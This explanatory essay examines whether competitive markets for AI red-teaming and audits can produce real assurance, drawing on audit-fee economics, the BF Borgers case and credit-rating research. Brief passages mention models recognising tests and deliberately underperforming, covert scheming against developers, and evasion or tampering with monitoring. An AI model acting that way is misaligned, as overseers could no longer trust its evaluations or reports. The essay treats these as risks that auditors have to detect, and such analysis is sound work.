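# Can competitive markets for red-teaming and audits produce real assurance of AI systems?

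## What counts as assurance of an AI system, and who sells it?

Companies that develop AI systems test them and publish claims about the results, such as that a model will not help anyone build a weapon or that thieves would struggle to copy it. Few outsiders can check these claims themselves. A small market for such checks has developed, and its sellers include non-profit research groups, security firms, accountants and crowds of freelance testers. Government institutes do similar work at public expense.

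Demand for AI assurance rose quickly in 2026. In September, several leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest developers from 2028 under a law the governor signed on 6 July, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026). Assurance services go by several names, and buyers who confuse them can end up with much less assurance than they think.

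### Red-teaming, evaluation, audit and assurance

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The company says the chatbot never recommends more than the maximum dose on the label, and that it hands the conversation to a pharmacist whenever a user mentions suicide.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make the system fail. A red-teamer might pose as a nurse, or spread one dangerous question over ten harmless-looking messages, and would count a single overdose recommendation as a success. An evaluation measures something about the system, such as how many of 3,000 dosing questions the chatbot answers wrongly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" broadly, for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation behind it, and uses "verification" only for confirming that one specific claim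 is true.

An audit examines a system or organisation against a stated standard and reports a conclusion. The chatbot's auditor would want the 3,000 answers and the red-teamers' notes, but would also ask about the company's practices, such as whether it tested the version it now sells, whether a sales manager can overrule the safety team, and how long it took anyone to notice when the handover to pharmacists last broke.

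Assurance is justified confidence, held by someone outside the developer, that a stated claim about an AI system is true. Red-teaming and audits may give it to a hospital, an insurer or a parent. A thorough test that nobody outside the company hears about may make a chatbot safer, but it gives outsiders no assurance.

### Finding flaws and showing that few remain

A red-teamer who gets a chatbot to recommend an overdose disproves the company's claim that it won't, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the claim is true.

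If the tests are a random sample of real use, their results can put an upper bound on the failure rate. If the chatbot fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* randomly drawn conversations contain no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. So 3,000 conversations without a failure support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below one in a thousand. At that rate, a chatbot that holds 100,000 conversations a day could still fail in up to a hundred of them. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million conversations without a failure.

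Red-teaming does not allow even this calculation, because attackers search for the rare questions that work instead of drawing questions at random. A clean result therefore depends on their skill and patience as well as on the chatbot. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on the worst that the system can do. They note the same problem in penetration testing, where a client pays skilled attackers to break into its own computers. A break-in shows that the defences are weak, but if the hired attackers fail, a better-resourced attacker might still succeed. AI adds another difficulty, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently, or deliberately underperform.

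For these reasons an audit is what economists call a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. For example, a driver who pays for a new gearbox may never learn whether the old one would have lasted. If an auditor finds no serious problem in the chatbot and no scandal follows, the buyer cannot tell whether the auditor worked hard, skimped on a system that happened to be sound, or missed a flaw that no user has found yet, because the report could read the same in each case.

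The driver wants an honest repair, but a developer may want a favourable conclusion more than it wants scrutiny. The hospital and the insurer want scrutiny but have no say in who carries it out. Under this client-pays arrangement, which is normal in financial auditing, the audited party chooses and pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues hope that credible audits would let careful developers stand out from rivals who make the same safety claims at lower cost. That can only work if readers can tell a rigorous audit from a weak one.

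### The AI Assurance Levels

One way to help them is to label each audit by how thoroughly the auditor investigated. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The costs below are their estimates, which they call highly uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Estimated cost |
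|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
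| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the model's workings; samples of training logs; decision and incident records; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; the right to examine any system, decision or process; constant monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring tools or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
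| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of hardware; unannounced visits by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

For the medicine chatbot, an AAL-1 auditor would run tests for a few weeks, read what the company handed over, and largely take its word for the rest. The auditor could then conclude only that they had found no glaring problems in that time. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the company's own tests, check that the tested version was the one on sale, and ask staff whether they followed the written release procedure. An AAL-3 conclusion is very likely true, though someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would still hesitate to rely on it when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 borrows from arms-control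 treaty verification and is proposed for uses such as checking an AI agreement between the United States and China.

The levels differ largely in the risk that an auditor's findings are correct but about the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several forms. An auditor may pass the public chatbot while the company runs a less guarded version for a large customer. The company may change a filter the week after the audit. A model that is safe in conversation may become dangerous once engineers connect it to a system that can place orders. Or the public service may be well defended while the model sits on a poorly protected server, from which a thief could take it and run it without any safeguards.

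In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 to be the highest level in current practice, and conceded that some other professions would not call it an audit. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 and that, with heavy investment, the higher levels would be possible in 2027 at the earliest. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

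Under this scheme, AAL-3 requires that someone other than the audited company pay the auditor, so a market in which companies pay for their own audits can reach only AAL-2, however good its auditors become. The levels grade effort and access. It is reasonable to expect an AAL-2 audit to catch more than an AAL-1 audit of the same company, but that expectation is based on reasoning and experience in other industries, not on trials in which auditors at both levels examined the same AI developer.

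### Who sells, who pays and who reads

The best-known sellers are small specialist evaluators. METR, a non-profit, studies what AI models can do on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers, and SecureBio covers biological risks. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. The developer chooses the evaluator, and the two negotiate a confidential contract. Evaluators of this kind are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers.

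Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). They rarely had more than a few weeks and sometimes had only days. Such tests come too late to catch dangers that arise while the company is using the model internally before release, and they reveal little about the company's own monitoring. The developer reads the full findings, but the public mostly gets a few lines in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model. Some developers do not even name the evaluators they used.

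That began to change in the autumn of 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a team from METR, which had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports, was starting to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also working as evaluators at Anthropic. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. Apollo Research welcomes the companies' commitments but warns that they may achieve little if evaluators get too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. Deeper access lets evaluators see much more of what they need, but developers still choose their evaluators.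 Anthropic also wrote the independence test for its evaluators, under which they should hold no equity in the company they examine.

Security firms test AI systems much as they do penetration testing. The client chooses and pays the testers, agrees on the rules with them, and receives a list of weaknesses ranked by severity, with advice on fixing them. Specialists such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs similarly test AI models' safeguards by looking for ways to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The work is valuable to the client, but outsiders seldom see the findings, so they get little assurance from it unless the client publishes them.

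Accounting firms sell a more conventional product, the SOC 2 report, in which an accountant reviews a company's policies, records and procedures and gives an opinion on its controls over the data it holds. The company chooses and pays the accountant, and its business customers usually read the report under a confidentiality agreement. Some leading AI developers buy these reports, but Brundage and colleagues find that checks on risks particular to AI, such as the theft of a trained model, are far less developed. They expect large professional firms to partner with specialist evaluators, and Accenture's work at Anthropic may be an early sign that big consultancies want to enter this market.

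On crowd platforms, testers largely decide for themselves whether to take part. In an audit contest, many reviewers examine the same code for a limited time and divide a prize pool. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. The developer funds the rewards, sets the rules and normally reads the findings first. Testers often have no more access than an ordinary user. A tester who finds nothing earns nothing and usually files no report, so the developer may get a good list of flaws but only a vague idea of how hard anyone looked for others.

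Government institutes are the largest of the specialist bodies. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, more than a hundred times their top estimate for an AAL-1 audit. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had substantially less. Taxpayers fund the institutes, so they have no fee to lose by reporting bad news. Some developers have let institutes see internal documents and a model's written reasoning, and both institutes have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But developers took part voluntarily, and governments publish only some of what they learn, though the British institute is more open than most.

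Developers can therefore influence evaluators through access as well as money. An evaluator that takes no fee from a developer still needs that developer's permission to examine the next model. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California lawmaker behind two new state laws on AI evaluators, says evaluators tell her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in" (Lost Coast Outpost, *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, 2026). Her account is second-hand and names nobody, but it describes the incentive that the contracts create.

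The small number of buyers makes the pressure worse. A common rule of thumb in other fields is that a client threatens an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An evaluator that earned its fees equally from five frontier developers would get 20% from each. Philanthropic funding eases this dependence but also brings suspicion. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in AI risk.

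### The shortage of auditors

There are few auditors to hire, whoever pays them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, mostly at a handful of non-profits and government institutes. They think these people, with help from academics and other experts, could cover the lower assurance levels broadly, but could not meet demand if every frontier developer asked for the highest. Bramwell (2026) says in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. Training more auditors will take time, and Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

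The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, who buy assessments, also reports a shortage. It writes that few organisations can assess AI systems rigorously and securely, and that few people combine skill in testing AI with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity. It adds that results are hard to compare because no technical standards exist for evaluating frontier capabilities, and that the field still lacks a settled way to fund its work.

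It describes three roles for outside assessors. They may confirm the developer's own work by re-running its tests, reviewing its methods or checking whether its conclusions follow from its evidence. They may test robustness by applying their own methods or attacking the safeguards. Or they may supplement the developer's staff with extra people and specialist knowledge. Confirmation and robustness testing can give outsiders assurance if someone publishes the results. Supplementation is closer to consulting. A developer that says it "worked with external experts" could mean any of the three.

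The Frontier Model Forum would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary", and it accepts that sufficiently independent teams inside the company could do some of the open-ended testing. Brundage and colleagues want deep access to internal information and do not count a company's internal auditors as independent. Each side has an interest in the question. The Forum represents the companies that would have to give assessors access, while some of the people arguing for rigorous audits work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would carry them out. Both sides agree that qualified assessors are scarce, and their agreement is more persuasive because their interests differ.

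### Three ways the market could fail

Auditors may bid too low for a first contract, even though scarce sellers can usually charge high prices. An auditor that has spent a year learning a developer's systems and winning its trust is expensive to replace, so it can later charge more than it costs to continue the work. Economists call that margin a quasi-rent. Firms competing for it may resort to low-balling, which means bidding below cost for a first audit in the hope of profitable repeat work. Suppose an honest AAL-2 audit costs $1 million and a newcomer offers one for $400,000. The newcomer must either absorb the loss or leave out some of the work, and because an audit is a credence good, readers of the report will struggle to tell which it did.

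Testing is the easiest part of an audit to leave out. A checkbox audit confirms that documents and procedures exist without testing whether they work. The medicine chatbot's auditor could inspect the policy on suicidal users, the training records and the safety committee's minutes, and never send a message at three in the morning to see whether a pharmacist answers. Such an audit is cheap, and easy to defend because the auditor followed the list. Brundage and colleagues see a bind for standard-setters, because rigid rules encourage box-ticking while loose ones let developers shop for a favorable opinion.

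Selective disclosure means letting the public see only chosen tests, auditors or results. It can mislead readers even when every auditor is competent and honest. Suppose a chatbot has a serious flaw, and each of five independent evaluators has a 50% chance of missing it. A developer that hires all five and can choose which report to publish has a 97% chance of getting at least one clean report.

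## Why do auditors bid below cost, and does it harm their work?

Bidding $400,000 for an audit that costs $1 million to perform can be an ordinary investment, because the winner gets the chance to audit the client again every year. The economist Linda DeAngelo modelled this in 1981, in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*. She concluded that competition leads auditors to bid below cost, and that the low bids do not themselves threaten auditors' independence. Much of the later research tests or disputes her model.

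### The price of a first audit

Suppose an auditor spends 100 a year auditing a company, plus a start-up cost *K* of 20 in the first year to learn how the company works. Each time the company changes auditors, it bears a switching cost *S* of 15, mostly in staff time spent explaining things again. The interest rate *r* is 10%, many equally good auditors want the work, and the audits continue indefinitely.

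Let *f* be the fee for a first audit and *F* the fee for each later one. If the incumbent charged too much, the company would move to a rival, which would charge *f* in the first year and *F* after that. This year, the company would pay *F* if it stayed, or *f* plus the switching cost *S* if it moved. Later years cost the same either way, so the most the incumbent can charge is *F* = *f* + *S*.

Bidders for a new client can see those later fees coming. They compete for them by cutting *f* until the whole relationship only breaks even. At that point the loss in the first year equals the present value of the margins in all the later ones:

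100 + *K* − *f* = (*F* − 100)/*r*

Together the two equations give a yearly margin of (*S* + *K*) × *r*/(1 + *r*), which is the auditor's quasi-rent, and a first-year loss of (*S* + *K*)/(1 + *r*). With these numbers the margin is 35 × 0.1/1.1, or about 3.2, and the loss is 35/1.1, or about 31.8. The auditor charges 88.2 for a first audit that costs it 120, and then 103.2 a year for later audits that cost it 100 each.

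The same formula helps judge the $400,000 bid. If an honest first audit costs $1 million, the bidder loses $600,000, and at 10% interest it breaks even only if the start-up and switching costs add up to $660,000. If those costs are much lower, the bidder has either misjudged the job or does not intend to do all of it. Outsiders would need to know both costs to tell whether this is the case, and they usually don't know either one.

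### What the auditor stands to lose

At the start of any later year, the client is worth 35 to its auditor: 3.2 from the coming audit and 31.8 from all later ones. A client that wants a more favorable report can threaten to switch auditors. In this simple version, switching would cost the client nothing extra, because a rival's first fee plus the cost of switching equals the fee the client pays now, but the auditor would lose 35.

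DeAngelo argued that this future income threatens the auditor's independence. The discount itself is harmless in her account, because the auditor has already spent the money and cannot get it back by behaving differently. An auditor who won the client without a discount would have just as much future income to lose.

Banning discounts could make matters worse. If no auditor may charge less than 120 for a first audit, a company that leaves its auditor must pay 120 plus the 15 it costs to switch. The incumbent can then charge 135 a year for work that costs 100. Its margin rises from 3.2 to 35, which gives it more reason to keep the client happy. Auditors who could no longer compete on price would look for other ways to win clients, which might include leniency.

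American legislators and regulators have worried about the discount itself since the 1970s. Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2019), in *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, describe two fears, that an underpaid auditor will cut back on necessary checks and that it will later go easy on the client to recoup the early loss. They object that the second fear treats a sunk cost as if it still mattered. A similar objection applies to the first, since an auditor who skips a $50,000 test saves $50,000 whatever the fee.

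But people often do try to recover their losses. Salehi and Nazemi, in *The Effect of the Winner's Curse Phenomenon in Low Balling*, ran computerised games in which players bid for audits whose cost was uncertain. On average, the players bid less than the theoretical equilibrium price. Those who made unexpected losses tried to break even by putting less effort into the audit, although players who had suffered penalties for poor work did better. A laboratory game leaves out professional training and the fear of losing a licence, but the results suggest that the discount can be harmful, particularly when the auditor did not foresee how large the loss would be.

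Regulators have also feared that firms would use cheap audits to win consulting work. An auditor that earns consulting profits from a client loses more if the client leaves, which strengthens the threat DeAngelo identified.

### Models in which the client knows more

In the simple version, everyone knows what the audit will cost, and nothing depends on what the auditor finds. Real clients usually know more about themselves than their auditors do. In Dye's model (*Informationally Motivated Auditor Replacement*, 1991), a client that knows more than its auditor is most likely to change auditors when its own information is favourable and the auditor's is not. Low-balling arises in his model because of how it affects what auditors are willing to attest, not because first audits cost more than later ones. If he is right, making it cheaper to start an audit would not end low-balling.

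In *An Information-Based Theory of Auditor Switching*, by contrast, the clients most likely to change auditors are those that are costly to audit. The incumbent knows how costly and risky a client is to audit, but an outside bidder does not, so the bidder tends to win when it has underestimated the job (the winner's curse). These clients pay less in total after changing. They also receive favourable reports more often, partly because an auditor is more likely to approve a costly client's flattering accounts by mistake.

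Under these two models, the same event has opposite explanations. An AI developer that replaced its evaluator after a critical report might know that its system was safer than the evaluator thought, or it might have found a newcomer who did not yet know where to look for problems. An outsider who knew only that the developer had changed evaluators and was paying less could not tell which.

Low-balling may even protect honest reporting. Lee and Gu (1998), in *Low balling, legal liability and auditor independence*, modelled a company whose manager may bribe the auditor to mislead the owner, and found that a low first fee combined with legal liability makes an efficient contract. The discount can work like a deposit that the auditor recovers through later fees only if it is reappointed. This gives leverage over the auditor to whoever decides on reappointment, whether that is the owner or the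 manager. In most AI audits so far, the developer's own management has chosen the evaluator.

### Do auditors really discount the first year?

Researchers who study audit fees mostly follow a method that Dan Simunic set out in 1980. They use a regression to predict each company's fee from its size, complexity and risk, then look for fees that differ from the prediction. Dozens of studies using this method have found that companies pay less in the year they change auditors. Barua and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of American companies published between 2011 and 2018, and 27 of them reported a statistically significant discount.

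Barua and colleagues argue that most of this discount results from how companies disclose audit fees. American companies usually change auditors partway through the year, after the old auditor has reviewed one or more quarterly reports, and they have to disclose only what they pay the new one. Researchers were therefore comparing fees for part of a year with other companies' fees for a full year. Barua and colleagues studied 46,970 company-years from 2004 to 2015, including 3,102 in which the company changed auditors, and found that the apparent discount depended heavily on which fee they counted.

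| Fee counted when a company changes auditors | Difference from the fee expected without a change |
|---|---|
| The old auditor's fee if disclosed, otherwise the new auditor's | About 45% lower |
| Both fees added together if disclosed, otherwise the new auditor's | About 2% lower |
| Both fees added together, leaving out companies that disclosed only one | About 6.5% higher |
| The new auditor's fee in its first full year | No significant difference |
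| The new auditor's fee in the year of the change, adjusted to a full year | About 15% higher |

The last figure is the least certain because it depends on estimating what a new auditor would have charged if appointed on the first day of the year, and only 17% of the changes came in the first quarter. The evidence against a large average discount is stronger, because several different corrections lead to the same conclusion. In their first full year with a new auditor, companies that had dismissed the old one did pay about 2% less than expected, but companies whose auditor had resigned paid more.

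These results count against the simple model, in which the first fee is always lower than the later ones. They don't show that auditors make money on first audits, because Barua and colleagues could observe only fees. A fee 15% above normal can still lose money if a first audit costs 30% more than a repeat one. Barua and colleagues also mention a 1999 model by Chan as a possible reason for the missing discount. In that model, auditors need not discount when they compete on specialist skill as well as price, because a company that wants a particular specialist has fewer alternatives.

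Average fees could hide some companies that did get a bargain, so Barua and colleagues also checked whether cheap first audits were worse. They found no link with later corrections to the accounts, auditors' warnings that a company might fail, or reports of weak financial controls. But their test counted any fee below the predicted one as a discount, so slightly cheap audits could have masked a problem with very cheap ones. They also cite a Chinese study by Huang and colleagues (2015), which found that manipulated earnings and penalties for bad auditing were more common with discounted first audits, but only when the individual partners who signed the audit changed along with the firm.

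### Does a more expensive auditor do better work?

Large accounting firms charge more than small ones. *Audit Fees* (2025) gives figures for more than 6,600 companies that file with the US regulator. The average audit fee reached a record $3.26 million in 2024, and the four largest firms held 69% of the market. PwC, the leader, charged an average of $5.5 million. The raw gap is weak evidence of a difference in quality, because the largest firms audit the largest companies, which take more work.

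A fee may be high because the auditor charges all its clients more than other firms would, or because it charges one client more than its usual rates imply. *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?* (2018) studied these separately and found that auditors who were generally expensive gave more assurance on average, but that extra charges on a particular audit did not reflect effort that improved quality. The extra charges might have paid for risk, avoidable delays or the incumbent's quasi-rent. On this evidence, an outsider can learn something about an auditor's work from its usual price, but much less from the price of a single audit.

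One explanation for large firms' better work is that they have more to lose. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, argues that quasi-rents can enforce quality if an auditor's income comes from many clients. The quasi-rent from one client tempts the auditor to please that client, but the quasi-rents from all the others give the auditor a reason to stay honest.

An auditor with fewer clients has a stronger incentive to give in to one of them. Suppose an auditor has *n* equally valuable clients, and one threatens to leave unless it gets a clean report. If the auditor refuses, it loses that client. If it gives in, it keeps them all unless someone exposes the false report, in which case it loses them all. Giving in is more profitable if the chance of exposure is below 1/*n*. That threshold is 1% for an auditor with 100 clients and 20% for an evaluator whose only clients are five AI developers.

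Evidence from financial auditing gives this some support. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) examined how auditors' local offices treated their largest clients, on whom they depended most. Among companies in possible financial distress, auditors were more likely to warn that the larger clients might fail. Larger clients in general also reported smaller accruals, which are accounting estimates that managers can use to flatter their results. The study attributes this strictness to auditors protecting their reputations. Larger clients may also attract more attention from investors and lawyers, which would make errors in their audits more likely to come out.

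### BF Borgers

BF Borgers, an accounting firm near Denver, had plenty of clients and still did very poor work. On 3 May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2024), charged the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with failures affecting more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023. The firm had 369 clients in that period, and the audits and reviews behind at least 75% of their filings did not meet professional standards. On Borgers's instructions, staff copied the previous year's working papers and changed the dates. The papers recorded planning meetings that never happened. The firm and Borgers agreed to pay $14 million in penalties and accepted a permanent ban from auditing public companies, without admitting or denying the findings.

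The firm had grown by taking on far more work than it could do. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American public companies, had already reported in *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022) that the firm went from 80 public-company clients in 2019 to 168 in 2021. One of its four partners in charge of audits was responsible for 147 of them, which left that partner less than two working days for each. Inspectors reviewed ten audits and found serious deficiencies in all of them. In one, the firm had checked whether revenue was genuine only by reading the company's own invoices.

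Inspectors had chosen those ten audits partly because they looked risky, so the result does not mean that every audit by the firm was bad. They also found mistakes in some of the companies' accounts, such as a wrong exchange rate, but did not establish that any accounts were materially misstated (wrong enough to matter to investors). The PCAOB says it often cannot tell, because it sees the auditor's papers and not the company's books. So even a specialist regulator could identify missing work more easily than the harm from it.

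Low fees seem to have been part of the firm's appeal. Chris Vanover, a former official of the accounting board, writes in Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting* (2024) that smaller companies benefited from the firm's low prices, and he blames the profession for competing too much on price. Joseph Floyd, an accounting consultant, asks in Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Fallout Is a Big Wakeup Call for Audit Committees* (2024) whether the clients' boards had paid so little that the audits became meaningless. Both are opinion pieces, and neither lists the firm's fees. The firm received $150,000 for its first annual audit of Donald Trump's media company, according to Quartz's *Trump Media’s audit firm sees its business practices come under scrutiny*. The median first-year fee in the study by Barua and colleagues, adjusted to a full year, was about $339,000,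 but many of those companies were larger and older than Trump Media was when it hired the firm.

The BF Borgers case is better evidence about cheap audits than about low-balling. In DeAngelo's model of low-balling, an auditor does the whole job at a loss and earns the money back later. Regulators say BF Borgers kept its costs down by not doing the job. In both cases the client sees a low bid followed by a clean report, so a careful auditor who is underbid cannot easily prove to the client which kind of firm won the contract.

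The case also shows a gap in the argument that having many clients keeps an auditor honest. The argument holds only if clients leave when they learn of bad work. Inspectors had found deficiencies in eight of the nine audits they examined in 2019, and the firm then doubled its client list. In January 2024, a year after the damning second report, it still had 173 public-company clients, by Vanover's count. By then Canada's audit regulator had stopped it from taking new clients there. Beyoud, White and Iacone (2024) reported in *Trump Media’s accounting firm has a 100% deficiency rate* that Trump Media called the coverage partisan when reporters raised the firm's record in April 2024. They also found that about 84% of the firm's clients traded outside the main stock exchanges. Many clients may have wanted the signature that the law required and cared little about the quality of the audit.

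Auditors outside the cheapest part of the market also had poor results. According to Beyoud and colleagues, inspectors found deficiencies in 40% of the audits they reviewed across the industry in 2022, and in 66% of those by BDO, a much larger firm than BF Borgers. BF Borgers was extreme in how little work it did and in faking the records. Stephen Foley of the *Financial Times* reported that by the time the SEC acted, the firm had the eighth-most public clients in the country but only ten certified accountants on its staff.

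### How well the model fits AI audits

AI audits have high start-up and switching costs. A new evaluator has to arrange secure access to unreleased models and work out which records to request, and the developer has to vet another group of outsiders before trusting them with its secrets. The work also repeats, since developers release models often and Illinois will require yearly audits. An incumbent evaluator therefore has a large quasi-rent to protect. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, it also has few other clients whose business would justify the risk of losing one.

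AI evaluation lacks the many equally good bidders that the model assumes. The few qualified evaluators specialise, so an expert in biological risks cannot simply replace a team that looks for scheming. Chan's argument suggests that such evaluators will have little need to discount. The danger DeAngelo described would remain even without discounts, because the incumbent would still have a valuable client to lose. Low bids may become more common as large consultancies enter the market, especially if they hope to sell the same developers other services.

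An evaluator with donors can charge a developer less than cost every year and never need to recover the difference from it. Its low price therefore does not necessarily mean that it expects a future quasi-rent or is skipping work, but it may make it harder for a firm without donors to enter the market. Contracts between evaluators and developers are confidential, so outsiders cannot yet study AI audit fees as they have studied accountants' fees.

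Making it easier to change evaluators would directly reduce the quasi-rent. If developers kept their records in a common format and each evaluator had to hand its notes to the next, both *K* and *S* would fall. In the worked example, cutting them from 20 and 15 to 10 and 5 would reduce the value of keeping the client from 35 to 15. But a developer could then more easily replace an evaluator whose report it disliked, unless someone else had the final say over the appointment.

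## Does more competition make auditors more lenient?

Competition makes it easier for clients to leave strict auditors for lenient ones. Auditors who want to keep their clients will adjust, even if no client asks for a lenient report. Audits differ from most markets, where it is good that customers can leave easily because, for example, a restaurant that serves bad food loses its diners. An auditor's customer is the company being audited, and it may think of a clean report as good service.

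The best evidence comes from credit ratings and vehicle inspections, where researchers can compare large numbers of verdicts. Raters and inspectors became more lenient as competition increased in several of these markets, but at least one newcomer succeeded by being stricter than the incumbent.

### Today's fee and tomorrow's credibility

Concern for its reputation should restrain a lenient auditor. If it passes bad systems, readers should eventually stop believing its reports, which makes them worthless to clients. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) uses a model of credit rating agencies to show when this restraint fails. These agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and the borrower, or issuer, pays the agency.

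In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability *p*. The agency's private assessment is correct with probability *e*. The agency sets a fee *φ*, makes its assessment and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it wants that rating published, so a poor rating earns the agency nothing. If the agency gives a good rating to an investment it privately judged bad, and the investment defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on, and it loses future profits worth *ρ*.

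An agency that judges an investment bad is right with probability *e*, and a bad investment defaults with probability *p*. The expected cost of lying is therefore *epρ*, and the agency inflates the rating whenever *φ* > *epρ*.

An auditor usually collects its fee whatever it concludes, so for an auditor *φ* is better understood as the future income it would lose if the client left. Suppose an AI evaluator would lose a client worth $1 million by reporting a serious flaw. Its assessments are right 90% of the time, and its reputation is worth $10 million. If flawed systems fail publicly 20% of the time, hiding the flaw has an expected cost of $1.8 million, so reporting it is more profitable. If the failure rate is only 5%, the expected cost drops to $450,000, and the evaluator makes more money by hiding the flaw.

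Inflated ratings are profitable in the model because some investors take them at face value. These may be fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how their investments perform, or who are allowed to buy only highly rated bonds. The more of these investors there are, the more an issuer will pay for an undeserved rating. Bolton and colleagues expect more inflation during booms, when investors check less and defaults are rarer. They cite research showing that ratings of mortgage-backed securities were least accurate at the peak of the American housing boom.

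Adding a second agency has mixed effects. A second good rating raises the investment's price by less than the first did, so agencies cannot charge as much and have less to gain from lying. But each agency also has less future profit to protect. In the model, competition does harm mainly because the issuer can choose to publish only the better rating. Under a wide range of assumptions, the market works better with one agency than with two. Other theorists have argued the opposite. They reason that losing a good reputation hurts an agency only if its customers have somewhere else to go.

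### Fitch's growth and the older agencies

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. A third agency, Fitch, issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used the fact that Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. In real estate, its average share of ratings rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, but in air, water and truck transport it rose only from 12% to 15%.

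They tested whether the older agencies' ratings rose most in the industries where Fitch gained the most share, after allowing for permanent differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry in the same year. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−, for about one company in five. When they compared each company only with itself over time and allowed for changes in its finances, the estimate fell to one in nine and the statistical evidence was weaker. For individual bonds, the estimate was about one in 17.

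Investors who know that ratings have drifted upwards can correct for it, but Becker and Milbourn also found that ratings had become less informative. The link between a bond's rating and the interest investors demanded was about a third weaker in industries where Fitch's share was high than where it was low. In one test, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated "speculative" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated higher, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

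Becker and Milbourn found almost no relation between Fitch's market share in an industry and that industry's borrowing or profits, which makes it less likely that Fitch grew fastest where ratings would have risen anyway. Companies that used Fitch also tended to have lower ratings from Moody's and S&P, which would hide a rise in ratings rather than create one. Becker and Milbourn concluded that competition had probably reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting. Issuers choosing among ratings is a less likely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all public American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays.

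An unmeasured trend within industries could still have affected both Fitch's share and the ratings. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved industry effects and found no relation between Fitch's share and rating levels. For government bonds, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that between 2000 and 2016, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. The corporate-bond result is suggestive, but basing the case against competition on it alone would be risky.

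### Emissions tests in New York

Vehicle inspections provide a cleaner test. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions at a fixed price, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on the test's price. Most also do repairs, so a loyal customer may be worth far more than the test fee. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the following year.

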